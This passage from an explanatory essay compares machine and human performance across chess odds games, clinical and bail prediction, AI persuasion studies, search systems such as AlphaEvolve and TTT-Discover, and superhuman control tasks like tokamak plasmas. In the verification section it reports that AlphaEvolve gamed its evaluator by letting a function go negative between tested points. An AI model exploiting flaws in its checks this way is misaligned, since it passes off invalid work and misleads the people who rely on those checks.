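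Leela has played some of the strongest players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes its matches against Hikaru Nakamura. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025), which reports on the knight match, calls him the world number two. Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* quotes Kaufman's account of four games against Jaan Ehlvest, a former world number five who is now 63. Kaufman also gives the score against Levy Rozman, a popular chess streamer, in the same forum thread. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman reports on a public contest in which the program gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight.

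| Human player's advantage | Player | Minutes for the game + seconds per move | Player's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Ehlvest, grandmaster | 3 + 0 | Lost 1–3 |
| Queen | Rozman, international master | 5 + 3 | Won 3–2 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 + 1 | Won 20–14 |
| Rook | Nakamura, grandmaster | 3 + 2 | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura, grandmaster | Fast ("blitz") | Lost 2–14 |

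Newman's claim about queen odds probably still holds for the world champion, but not for grandmasters in general. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a person must now be almost as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games with an extra queen. Carlsen is far stronger than that. Ehlvest thought he lost mainly because he moved faster than he needed to, and four or five games prove little. The queen-for-knight contest is better evidence. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of its time limits, and of all the players who tried, only Xiong finished ahead.

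People do much better with more time. In the Jerusalem tournament, 17 players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program still moved at blitz speed. In 31 games with an extra rook, the players, whose average Elo rating was 2166, won 5, drew 8 and lost 18. Leela Chess Zero uses these games to put the program's strength without a rook at 2321, compared with 2909 in fast games against top grandmasters. On the Elo scale, a player d points stronger has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so with this difference of about 600 points the stronger player should score 97%. Some of the difference may come from comparing different groups, since many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their strength. But slow thinking clearly causes a good part of the human shortfall in fast chess.

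At the longer time limit, Kaufman estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 with an extra knight. In multiplication, by contrast, no imaginable handicap would give a person a chance. The chess program plays to exploit human errors, so the results exaggerate how well it would do against a flawless opponent, but not how often people make mistakes. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an extra rook unless an automatic check rated their moves at least 97% accurate, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

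### Predictions about patients and defendants

Researchers have also found room to improve on human performance in judgements that matter more in everyday life than chess or multiplying 1,000-digit numbers. Some of the machines they used to show this were very simple.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas'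 advantage persisted against more experienced clinicians and was larger when clinicians could draw on an interview.

The formulas probably win largely because they give each fact the same weight every time, whereas a clinician may weigh the same fact differently from one occasion to the next. But the comparison leaves out much of a clinician's work, since no formula in these studies noticed the symptoms, decided which facts to record or treated the patient. Formulas also need a record of past outcomes and can miss rare facts that matter. Meehl's own example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict that he will go again, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg would not. And a margin of 10% after decades of research suggests either that the formulas were crude, which would mean there is more room for improvement, or that the outcomes were hard for anyone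 to predict, which would mean there is little.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions in New York City with an algorithm's predictions. When judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, they are legally supposed to consider the risk that the defendants won't return to court. The algorithm was trained to predict that risk from defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, using hundreds of thousands of cases from 2008 to 2013. In a simulation, using its predictions could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

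This comparison is difficult because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers dealt with this by relying on differences in leniency among judges, who receive cases more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, identified which of them the algorithm would have jailed, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

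The simulation still leaves out things a judge may legitimately care about, such as whether a defendant has children or a job to lose. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could also improve on the judges at several other goals, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, but they couldn't test goals that the data did not record. Arrest records also reflect where the police patrol, and real judges can overrule an algorithm's advice. The results are good evidence that judges predict missed court dates badly, but weaker evidence that an algorithm would make better bail decisions overall.

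### Persuading people

Persuasion seems a more natural human strength than statistics, since our ancestors spent a lot of time trying to persuade one another. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

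The researchers tried to give the human persuaders a fair chance. Some had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 online workers. Others were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders in these groups won up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

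| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

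The AI led mostly because it was faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so there is no sign that it argued better word for word. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely related to how much opinions shifted. The number of accurate claims predicted the shift less well, so being more persuasive does not necessarily mean leaving the audience better informed.

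In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These comparisons leave out the settings in which human persuaders may be strongest. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. Participants had chosen to take part in a paid study, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small decision. The chat software also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI-written messages out but may have slowed the human persuaders.

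The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who responded to a follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

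### Where the ceiling may be close

Machines have less room to exceed human performance when human judgement defines the right answer, as with the meaning of a sentence. In ImageNet, human labels determined the score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a 2016 program with an error rate of 3.3%, whose developers attributed only 43% of its errors to difficult images or real mistakes by the program. They attributed the other 57%, or about 1.9 percentage points, to wrong labels or labels that did not allow for a reasonable alternative. A better program could have removed those errors only by learning to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

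Persuasion does not have this limit, even though a human audience also decides whether an argument has worked. People can be the final judges of a result without being good at producing it, and no persuader knows in advance which argument will work best.

Some games have a known limit on how well anyone can play. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that draughts (checkers in the US) ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to perfect. He was world champion for much of the second half of the twentieth century and lost fewer than ten serious games in more than 40 years, so no machine could have had much of an advantage over him.

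The ceiling can also depend on the goal. A machine that has reached it against perfect opponents may still have plenty of room to improve against ordinary ones. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. No opponent can expect to beat it in the long run, so it has essentially no room to improve at not losing. But it doesn't win as much as possible from weak players, because a strategy designed to be unbeatable doesn't adapt to their particular mistakes. By contrast, the chess program that plays without a queen has its best chance of winning when it relies on human errors.

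In chaotic systems, small errors grow so quickly that nobody can predict far ahead. Suppose that the error in a forecast starts at δ₀ and doubles every T seconds, as it might for a set of colliding balls. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it remains useful for

t = T × log₂(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doubling times, or ten seconds if errors double every second. A more intelligent machine can make better use of the measurements, but it cannot calculate what nobody measured. Weather forecasts have the same problem. Newman considers whether all of science is like this, so that even an AI the size of a planet would have to run one laboratory trial after another. He calls the idea coherent but sees no evidence for it.

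It is harder to assess how far people are from the best possible performance on open-ended problems. If every step offers b options, planning d steps ahead involves b^d possible sequences. With ten options at each step, a machine that can examine a thousand times as many sequences looks only three steps further ahead. In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, Newman suggests that this growth might make it increasingly hard to exceed a certain level of ability, and that people may already be near that level. He points out that computers' lead over people has so far been smaller in more complex domains. This fits his suggestion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that AI was still immature.

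The same essay contains an argument that complex problems leave a lot of room for improvement. If a poor programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Small advantages can multiply in the same way across the layers of a large project, so someone who is 20% better at each of five layers would be about 2.5 times as productive overall (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Looking three steps further ahead may also help a great deal, as it often does in chess.

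Newman thought that superintelligent AI might speed up AI research threefold or a thousandfold, and did not know which. A thousandfold speedup would require that people routinely miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already had. If progress instead depends on a series of experiments, each informing the next, even a far better researcher would spend much of the time waiting for results. The discovery of Karatsuba's method needed no new data, but such examples do not show how many similar discoveries people have overlooked.

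### When a better result is worth little more

Closing a large gap in performance can add little value. AI Impacts gives the examples of choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number, where people already get most of the available benefit. A machine that ranked every dish on the menu perfectly would make lunch only slightly better.

In some tasks, a machine can reduce the effort but cannot improve the result. Newman discusses a well-known puzzle in which two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. One can find the fly's total distance by adding up the infinite series of its shorter and shorter trips, but it is easier to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Both methods give the same answer, and no machine can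 find a better one.

Other parts of a process can also prevent a better worker from achieving more. Newman's examples include customer support agents, who can talk only as fast as their customers, and workers on an assembly line, who can't move faster than the line.

In a contest, however, a small lead can matter a lot. A campaign that persuades slightly more voters may win the election. But if its rival uses an equally good machine, much of the advantage may disappear, and both sides may have paid for better persuasion without changing the result.

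The value of a small improvement also depends on how often somebody can use it. Suppose an experienced driver plans a delivery route of 102 kilometres when the shortest possible route is 100. Saving 2 kilometres would hardly justify the trouble of finding the shortest route by hand, but a company with 10,000 vans would save 20,000 kilometres a day if each van's daily route were 2 kilometres shorter.

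## How do machines become better than the people they learn from?

A language model starts its training by learning to predict what people have written, which seems to tie it to their level. A perfect imitation of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turn this suspicion into a short proof. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the training data, and the machine gives each answer exactly as often as the experts did. If Rᵢ is the average score of expert i, the machine's average score is

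R = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ.

Some machines beat the people they learned from by departing from exact imitation, and others by learning from something besides people. A machine that imitates a group of experts exactly can't beat the best of them, because it performs at the group's average.

### Five mechanisms

Cunningham, who distinguishes the four senses of "superhuman", also describes five mechanisms by which a machine trained on human answers can outperform the people who gave them.

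Machines can become better than the people they learn from partly because of what Cunningham calls noise. People make different mistakes, and a machine that learns the typical answer cancels some of them out. When three people guessed the depths of two wells, their pooled guess had a mean squared error of 11.1, compared with 13 for the best single person. A machine that learned the pooled guess would be superhuman in the weak, medium and strong senses. It would still be far from the super-strong standard, an error of 1, which comes from taking the best person's guess on each question. Cunningham doesn't expect averaging to reach that standard. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody makes, and all three people had guessed too deep.

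Another mechanism is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to a question about insects will answer like an entomologist. If person A wrote only about the first well and person B only about the second, the machine would be off by 1 on each and would exactly match the super-strong bar. It could not beat that bar by copying, because each of its answers comes from a person. The mechanism also depends on who writes about each subject. A question about astrology may get an astrologer's answer, and if everyone wrote about everything, the machine would learn a blend of informed and uninformed opinion.

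Interpolation means combining what different people know. Suppose a café sells eggs, toast and coffee together for £12, and the price of a meal is the sum of its parts. One customer knows that the meal costs £9 without coffee, and another that it costs £10 without toast. Neither can work out the price of eggs alone, but a machine that has read both their reviews can subtract £3 for the coffee and £2 for the toast from £12 to get £7. It can answer correctly when no person can, so it can pass even the super-strong bar. Cunningham suggests that a language model could translate between two languages even if no one speaks both, though he knew of no confirmed case.

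A machine may also have better priors, meaning assumptions about which patterns are likely before it sees any data. One that readily picks up cycles could learn from old records of the night sky to predict a planet's position better than the astronomers who wrote them. This too could pass the super-strong bar, but the user might have to ask in the right way. The model may give the answer a person would give if asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but give its own, better prediction if asked to complete an observer's log entry for that date. Cunningham had no clear example from language models, but the simple formulas that predicted better than clinicians are an older case.

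The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which people can apply but can't explain. Many people who can't write a good summary can recognise one. Cunningham cites an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. A machine that learns what people like can search for something they would like more than anything a person has produced. Finding it would again make the machine superhuman in the super-strong sense.

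### Experiments with weak teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the noise mechanism on chess. They drew on a database of about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three models, one on the games of players rated no higher than 1000, one with the limit at 1300 and one with the limit at 1500. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result of each game, with no board or rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

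A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most likely move. At temperature 1, it chooses each move about as often as the players did, which is the exact imitation in the proof. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six blunders. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, and near 0 it plays that move almost every time. Lowering the temperature is like holding a majority vote among the players.

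At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its teachers played less varied moves, and they found less variety in the data as the rating limit rose. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the teachers, so it can't correct a blunder that most of them would make. It helped most in a few critical positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

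This is good evidence that a machine can beat its teachers, but 1500 is a modest rating, so it is no evidence that a machine can beat the best players. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested more of the mechanisms by controlling what each teacher knew. They made up facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The false answers were so scattered that the true one was usually the most common. This was a favourable test of voting, because real people often share misconceptions. Abreu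 and colleagues therefore also tested specialists who knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough specialists, the model's accuracy was close to 100%.

Combining facts from different experts was much harder. Naming the mayor of the town where somebody was born, for example, may require one expert's knowledge of birthplaces and another's of mayors. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions of this type that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. Varied phrasing in the training data raised the model's accuracy to 37%, and letting it write down the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%. So the mechanism that matters most for exceeding every expert was also the least reliable, at least in small models. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of entirely new skills.

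### Learning from a check

Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, separates models that mostly spread existing human knowledge from those that add to it. He expects a language model trained on human judgement to reach the limits of human expertise but rarely exceed them. To go further, developers can train the model on feedback from the world itself, commonly through verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a proof checker or a measured running time.

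Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list. The model writes eight programs, and the checker runs each on some test lists, giving it a reward of 1 if it sorts them all correctly and 0 otherwise. If two programs pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above average and the six failures 0.25 below. The training software then adjusts the model to make the successful programs more likely and the failed ones less likely. It repeats this over many tasks.

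Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, or even know one. The same is true for programs that learn chess by playing against themselves, because the rules determine who has won however strange the moves were. But if all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason developers usually begin with a model that has already learned to imitate people, since random text would almost never pass the test. It also helps if the check can give partial credit, for example by measuring how fast a program runs.

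### Propose, test and select

A model can use an automatic check to find something new even if it does not learn from the check. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the user provides a problem description, a simple starting program and an automatic evaluator that scores each result. The system takes some of the best programs so far, has a language model propose altered versions, runs and scores them, and keeps the better ones for the next round. The collection of programs improves without any change to the language model.

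Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. The programs it wrote usually searched for the object rather than building it directly. Each had a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow request to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

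AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours, and beating the published record on one inequality cost a few dollars in language model fees. Georgiev and colleagues think the system is best at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They doubt it is the right tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Its advantage over mathematicians in these experiments was therefore largely speed and cost.

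People still contributed a great deal. AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one experiment, it searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property and kept missing the best known size. When the researchers told it only that a set of that size was possible, it immediately began to find smaller sets and eventually reached the target. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Preparation in the other study took a few hours, probably because a mathematical inequality often comes with a ready-made score.

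The approach does not depend on one company's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The approach also has uses outside mathematics. According to Google DeepMind's own *AlphaEvolve* (2026), algorithms that the system optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Google also says that the system has helped to correct errors in DNA sequencing.

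### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with training. Its method, TTT-Discover, keeps adjusting the language model while it works on one problem. In each round, the software picks earlier solutions to build on, has the model generate 512 new attempts, scores them and trains the model on the scores. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, it returns the best solution found. This costs about $500 a problem with an open model from OpenAI.

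Ordinary training raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer. Suppose that one approach always scores 5, while another scores 10 once in ten attempts and 0 the rest of the time. Their averages are 5 and 1, so ordinary training favours the safe approach and never gets past 5. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward and E the average over attempts. The larger β is, the more weight the highest rewards get. With β = 1, the safe approach is worth 5 and the risky one log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰) ≈ 7.7, so training now favours the risky one.

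One problem that Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose was posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size so that, when every number in the second group is subtracted from every number in the first, the most frequent difference occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once. As n grows, the lowest achievable count divided by n approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. A good way of splitting the numbers proves an upper limit on that constant.

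The table compares TTT-Discover's results on this and four other tasks with the best human result, the best earlier AI result and the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model without further training. The two chip tasks involve writing programs for AI calculations, which are timed in microseconds, and the contest is a programming competition about placing a fishing net.

| Task | Better result | Best human | Earlier AI | Separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
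|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's constant, upper limit | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for Nvidia A100 chip | Lower | 4,531 | None | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Program for AMD MI300X chip | Lower | 1,654 | None | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| Fishing-net contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

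The improvements differ greatly in size. The A100 program takes less than half as long as the best human one. The contest score is barely above the human winner's, and TTT-Discover began that task from an AI-written program that would already have finished fifth. It did not beat the best human on the AMD chip or AlphaEvolve on the autocorrelation inequality. Mathematicians have proved that Erdős's constant is greater than 0.379005, so the new result closes less than 3% of the gap between that limit and the human record. Still, the result is better than anything mathematicians had found in 70 years, so TTT-Discover is superhuman on that question even in the super-strong sense.

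Training was not needed for every record, since the separate attempts also beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's problem. It mattered more for the chip programs. In one comparison on an Nvidia H100 chip, the best human program took 1,371 microseconds and the full method's best took 1,203. The same search without training produced a program that took 2,061 microseconds. Training without building on earlier solutions produced one that took 5,274, hardly better than separate attempts.

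*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not compare the methods using the same amount of computing. They allowed the same number of attempts, but training takes additional computing. In the coding experiments in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, where rewards were easier to obtain, one or two rounds of training worked best and further training made the results worse. Long training on one problem therefore seems most useful when good solutions are rare.

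### How can anyone check work they could not do?

A buyer can also use the check that trains a machine to decide whether to trust its work. Suppose a machine solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $1. Without any check, the buyer gets a wrong answer 99 times out of 100. If a reliable automatic check costs one cent, a correct answer costs ($1 + $0.01)/0.01 = $101 on average. If an expert has to examine every attempt for $500, it costs ($1 + $500)/0.01 = $50,100.

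When correct answers are rare, the check has to be extremely reliable. Out of 10,000 attempts by this machine, about 100 are correct. A check that wrongly accepts 1% of the other 9,900 lets through 99 wrong answers, so nearly half of the answers that pass are wrong. Training or selection can make this worse by rewarding attempts that exploit flaws in the check. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such flaws. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, a program can raise its score by letting the function dip below zero between them, and a buyer who relies on the same evaluator will not notice.

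A check can also work as intended but measure the wrong thing. The competition organisers who reviewed TTT-Discover's chip programs praised them, but warned that storing some numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed, might cause errors in full-scale use. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the method's improved algorithm for cleaning up gene measurements, pointed out that a higher benchmark score may not lead to more biological insight.

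For much other work, the only standard is expert opinion. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that we may not notice when machines become superhuman there. He imagines that researchers in 1970 had asked grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. This would have worked well for decades, while the programs were weaker than the graders. Once the programs were stronger, the grandmasters would have marked down good moves they didn't understand. A machine that detects a cancer too faint for any doctor to see would likewise appear to have made a mistake.

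Chess programs play one another, so their results show which is stronger without anyone grading the moves. Few other tasks have an opponent and a clear winner, but many have an outcome that people can observe later. A hospital could check which of the patients flagged by the machine developed cancer within a year, though Manheim doubts that anybody would bother. Treatments are harder to judge, because doctors who reject a machine's odd-looking prescription never find out whether it would have worked. A trial could answer that question, but only if doctors and patients were willing to try the prescription.

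Mathematics has a better remedy, because a proof checker doesn't need to be more capable than the machine that wrote the proof. Georgiev and colleagues used a checker called Lean on a three-dimensional result that AlphaEvolve had suggested and another AI system had proved. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for their software to translate into Lean, so they checked it by hand. Even when a Lean proof is correct, people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether the result is new or interesting.

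Some results are easy to check without a formal proof. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed TTT-Discover's result on Erdős's problem, explained that checking it only requires evaluating the proposed function at a limited set of points and confirming that it meets the constraints. This takes far less work than finding the function, but it shows only that the result is valid. Proving that no better one exists may be much harder. A buyer who wants a faster program or a shorter delivery route often doesn't need that proof and only needs to know that the new one works and beats the old one.

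## What tasks can machines do that no person could?

Mathematicians had worked on Erdős's problem for decades before a machine beat their record, but nobody has steered a fusion plasma by hand, because the plasma can hit the wall of its container before a person notices it has moved. Brynjolfsson argues that engineers often find it easier to build a machine that is superhuman at a new task than one that matches ordinary people at everyday tasks. For example, machines can etch millions of transistors onto a piece of silicon but struggle to pick the ripest blueberry from a bush. However, Brynjolfsson's examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a list of the new tasks at which machines failed.

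### How many people would it take?

A thousand people may be able to do a task that one person can't, which is why Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with large organisations. A task that only machines do may be impossible for one person, impossible for any number of people, or possible for people but too expensive.

What a machine can do that no person could depends on which human limit it removes. Enough clerks with pencils could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, one step at a time, so it is fairer to compare the machine with what people could achieve using their own methods rather than the machine's.

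| Human limit | Example | Could one person do it? | Could any number of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Holding a fusion plasma in shape | No | No |
| Volume | Choosing which particle collisions to record | No | Only if somebody could store all the data first |
| Hidden patterns | Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina | Not without special training, if at all | Not if none of them can see the pattern |
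| Interacting variables | Finding the shapes of 200 million proteins | No | Mostly, by experiment, but nobody could afford it |

### Reaction time

Designers normally make an aircraft stable, so it tends to return to its course after a gust. NASA (2021) explains that conventional aircraft achieve this by balancing the wings' lift with a downward force on the tail, which adds drag. The X-29, an experimental American plane with forward-swept wings, avoided this drag but was highly unstable. Its computers sensed conditions such as its speed and angle in the air, and adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

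The plane's flight computers made one adjustment every 25 milliseconds, whereas people need about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. Time's *Winging It Backwards*, a report on the first flight, states that no pilot could react fast enough to keep the plane in the air. NASA historian Christian Gelzer told CNN that, according to the engineers, if all three computers had failed together, the plane would have broken up before the pilot could eject. The pilot still decided where to fly. People can control an unstable plane if it strays slowly enough for them to correct it, as the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft did.

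Fusion plasma leaves much less time. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have come apart into charged particles. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it to keep its heat, but also makes it more likely to shoot up or down into the wall. In Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center stretched a plasma until this instability had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second. A small displacement z₀ then grows after t seconds to roughly

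z = z₀ × e^(1,400t).

A displacement of 1 millimetre becomes 1.15 millimetres after a tenth of a millisecond, which a controller can easily correct. If it kept growing at this rate, it would reach 75 centimetres, half the height of the vessel, in less than 5 milliseconds. A person would take about 40 times as long to react.

No number of people could hold such a plasma. Two thousand operators could take turns so that one of them issued a command every tenth of a millisecond, but each command would respond to the plasma as it was a fifth of a second earlier.

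Degrave and colleagues used a neural network that takes in magnetic measurements and the desired plasma current, position and shape. It sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it in a simulator, rewarding it for staying close to the targets, and then ran it on the real tokamak without further adjustment. In a basic test, they aimed to keep the shape within 2 centimetres of the target and the current within 5 kiloamperes. The typical errors were 0.75 centimetres and 0.62 kiloamperes. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

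However, tokamaks had relied on automatic control long before this experiment. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that conventional controllers usually work, and that existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas too. But engineers have to redesign much of a conventional controller whenever they want a new plasma shape. Machines were already handling the millisecond reactions that no person could, and AI took over part of the engineers' design work.

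Learned controllers have since spread to other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of networks on DIII-D, a larger machine in San Diego. The networks issued commands every quarter of a millisecond, directly from raw sensor readings. One of the earlier networks let the plasma's outer edge drift much closer to the wall when the heating was stronger than in training. The later ones kept the overall shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. Each network took less than a day to train but worked only with a particular arrangement of the machine's coil connections.

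A tokamak needs many kinds of control at once, but most machine-learning tools for the job have been stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework that runs several machine-learning models together. Its developers used it in five experiments, including one in which it predicted a type of instability and acted to prevent it. In SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, co-lead author Andy Rothstein estimates that a focused human operator responds in seconds, while PACMAN typically takes about 20 milliseconds. This is still far too slow for the vertical movement described above, which faster control loops handle. PACMAN is meant for slower changes, such as those in the plasma's temperature and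 density, and people still choose its goals.

None of this is in routine use yet. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise shaping on the same Swiss tokamak that Degrave and colleagues used, but leaves routine operation to future work.

The newest work is on planning experiments, which has no millisecond deadline. Engineers plan the start of an experiment by trial and error in a simulator, retuning the controller for each attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one network to handle a family of plans for EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The network moved the plasma off the wall into the intended kind of magnetic configuration in 86% of 1,024 simulated tests. In 58% of the tests, the plasma was still in that configuration at the end of the 1.2-second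 run. For the highest target currents, this happened in only 28% of tests, possibly because some of those targets are physically impossible to reach. People can already do this planning, so the network saves labour rather than doing something no person could.

### Volume

At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of the two largest detectors. Each crossing can produce dozens of collisions, most of a well-known kind. Recording every crossing would mean storing tens of terabytes a second, so a system called a trigger selects which ones to keep.

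The trigger works in two stages. In the first, custom electronics check coarse readings of the energy and the tracks of certain particles for signs of something interesting, such as a very energetic electron. In the ATLAS detector, they have had about 2.5 microseconds to select a crossing before its full data are lost. They pass on at most about 100,000 crossings a second, or one in 400. Ordinary computers then examine these in more detail and keep a few thousand a second or fewer.

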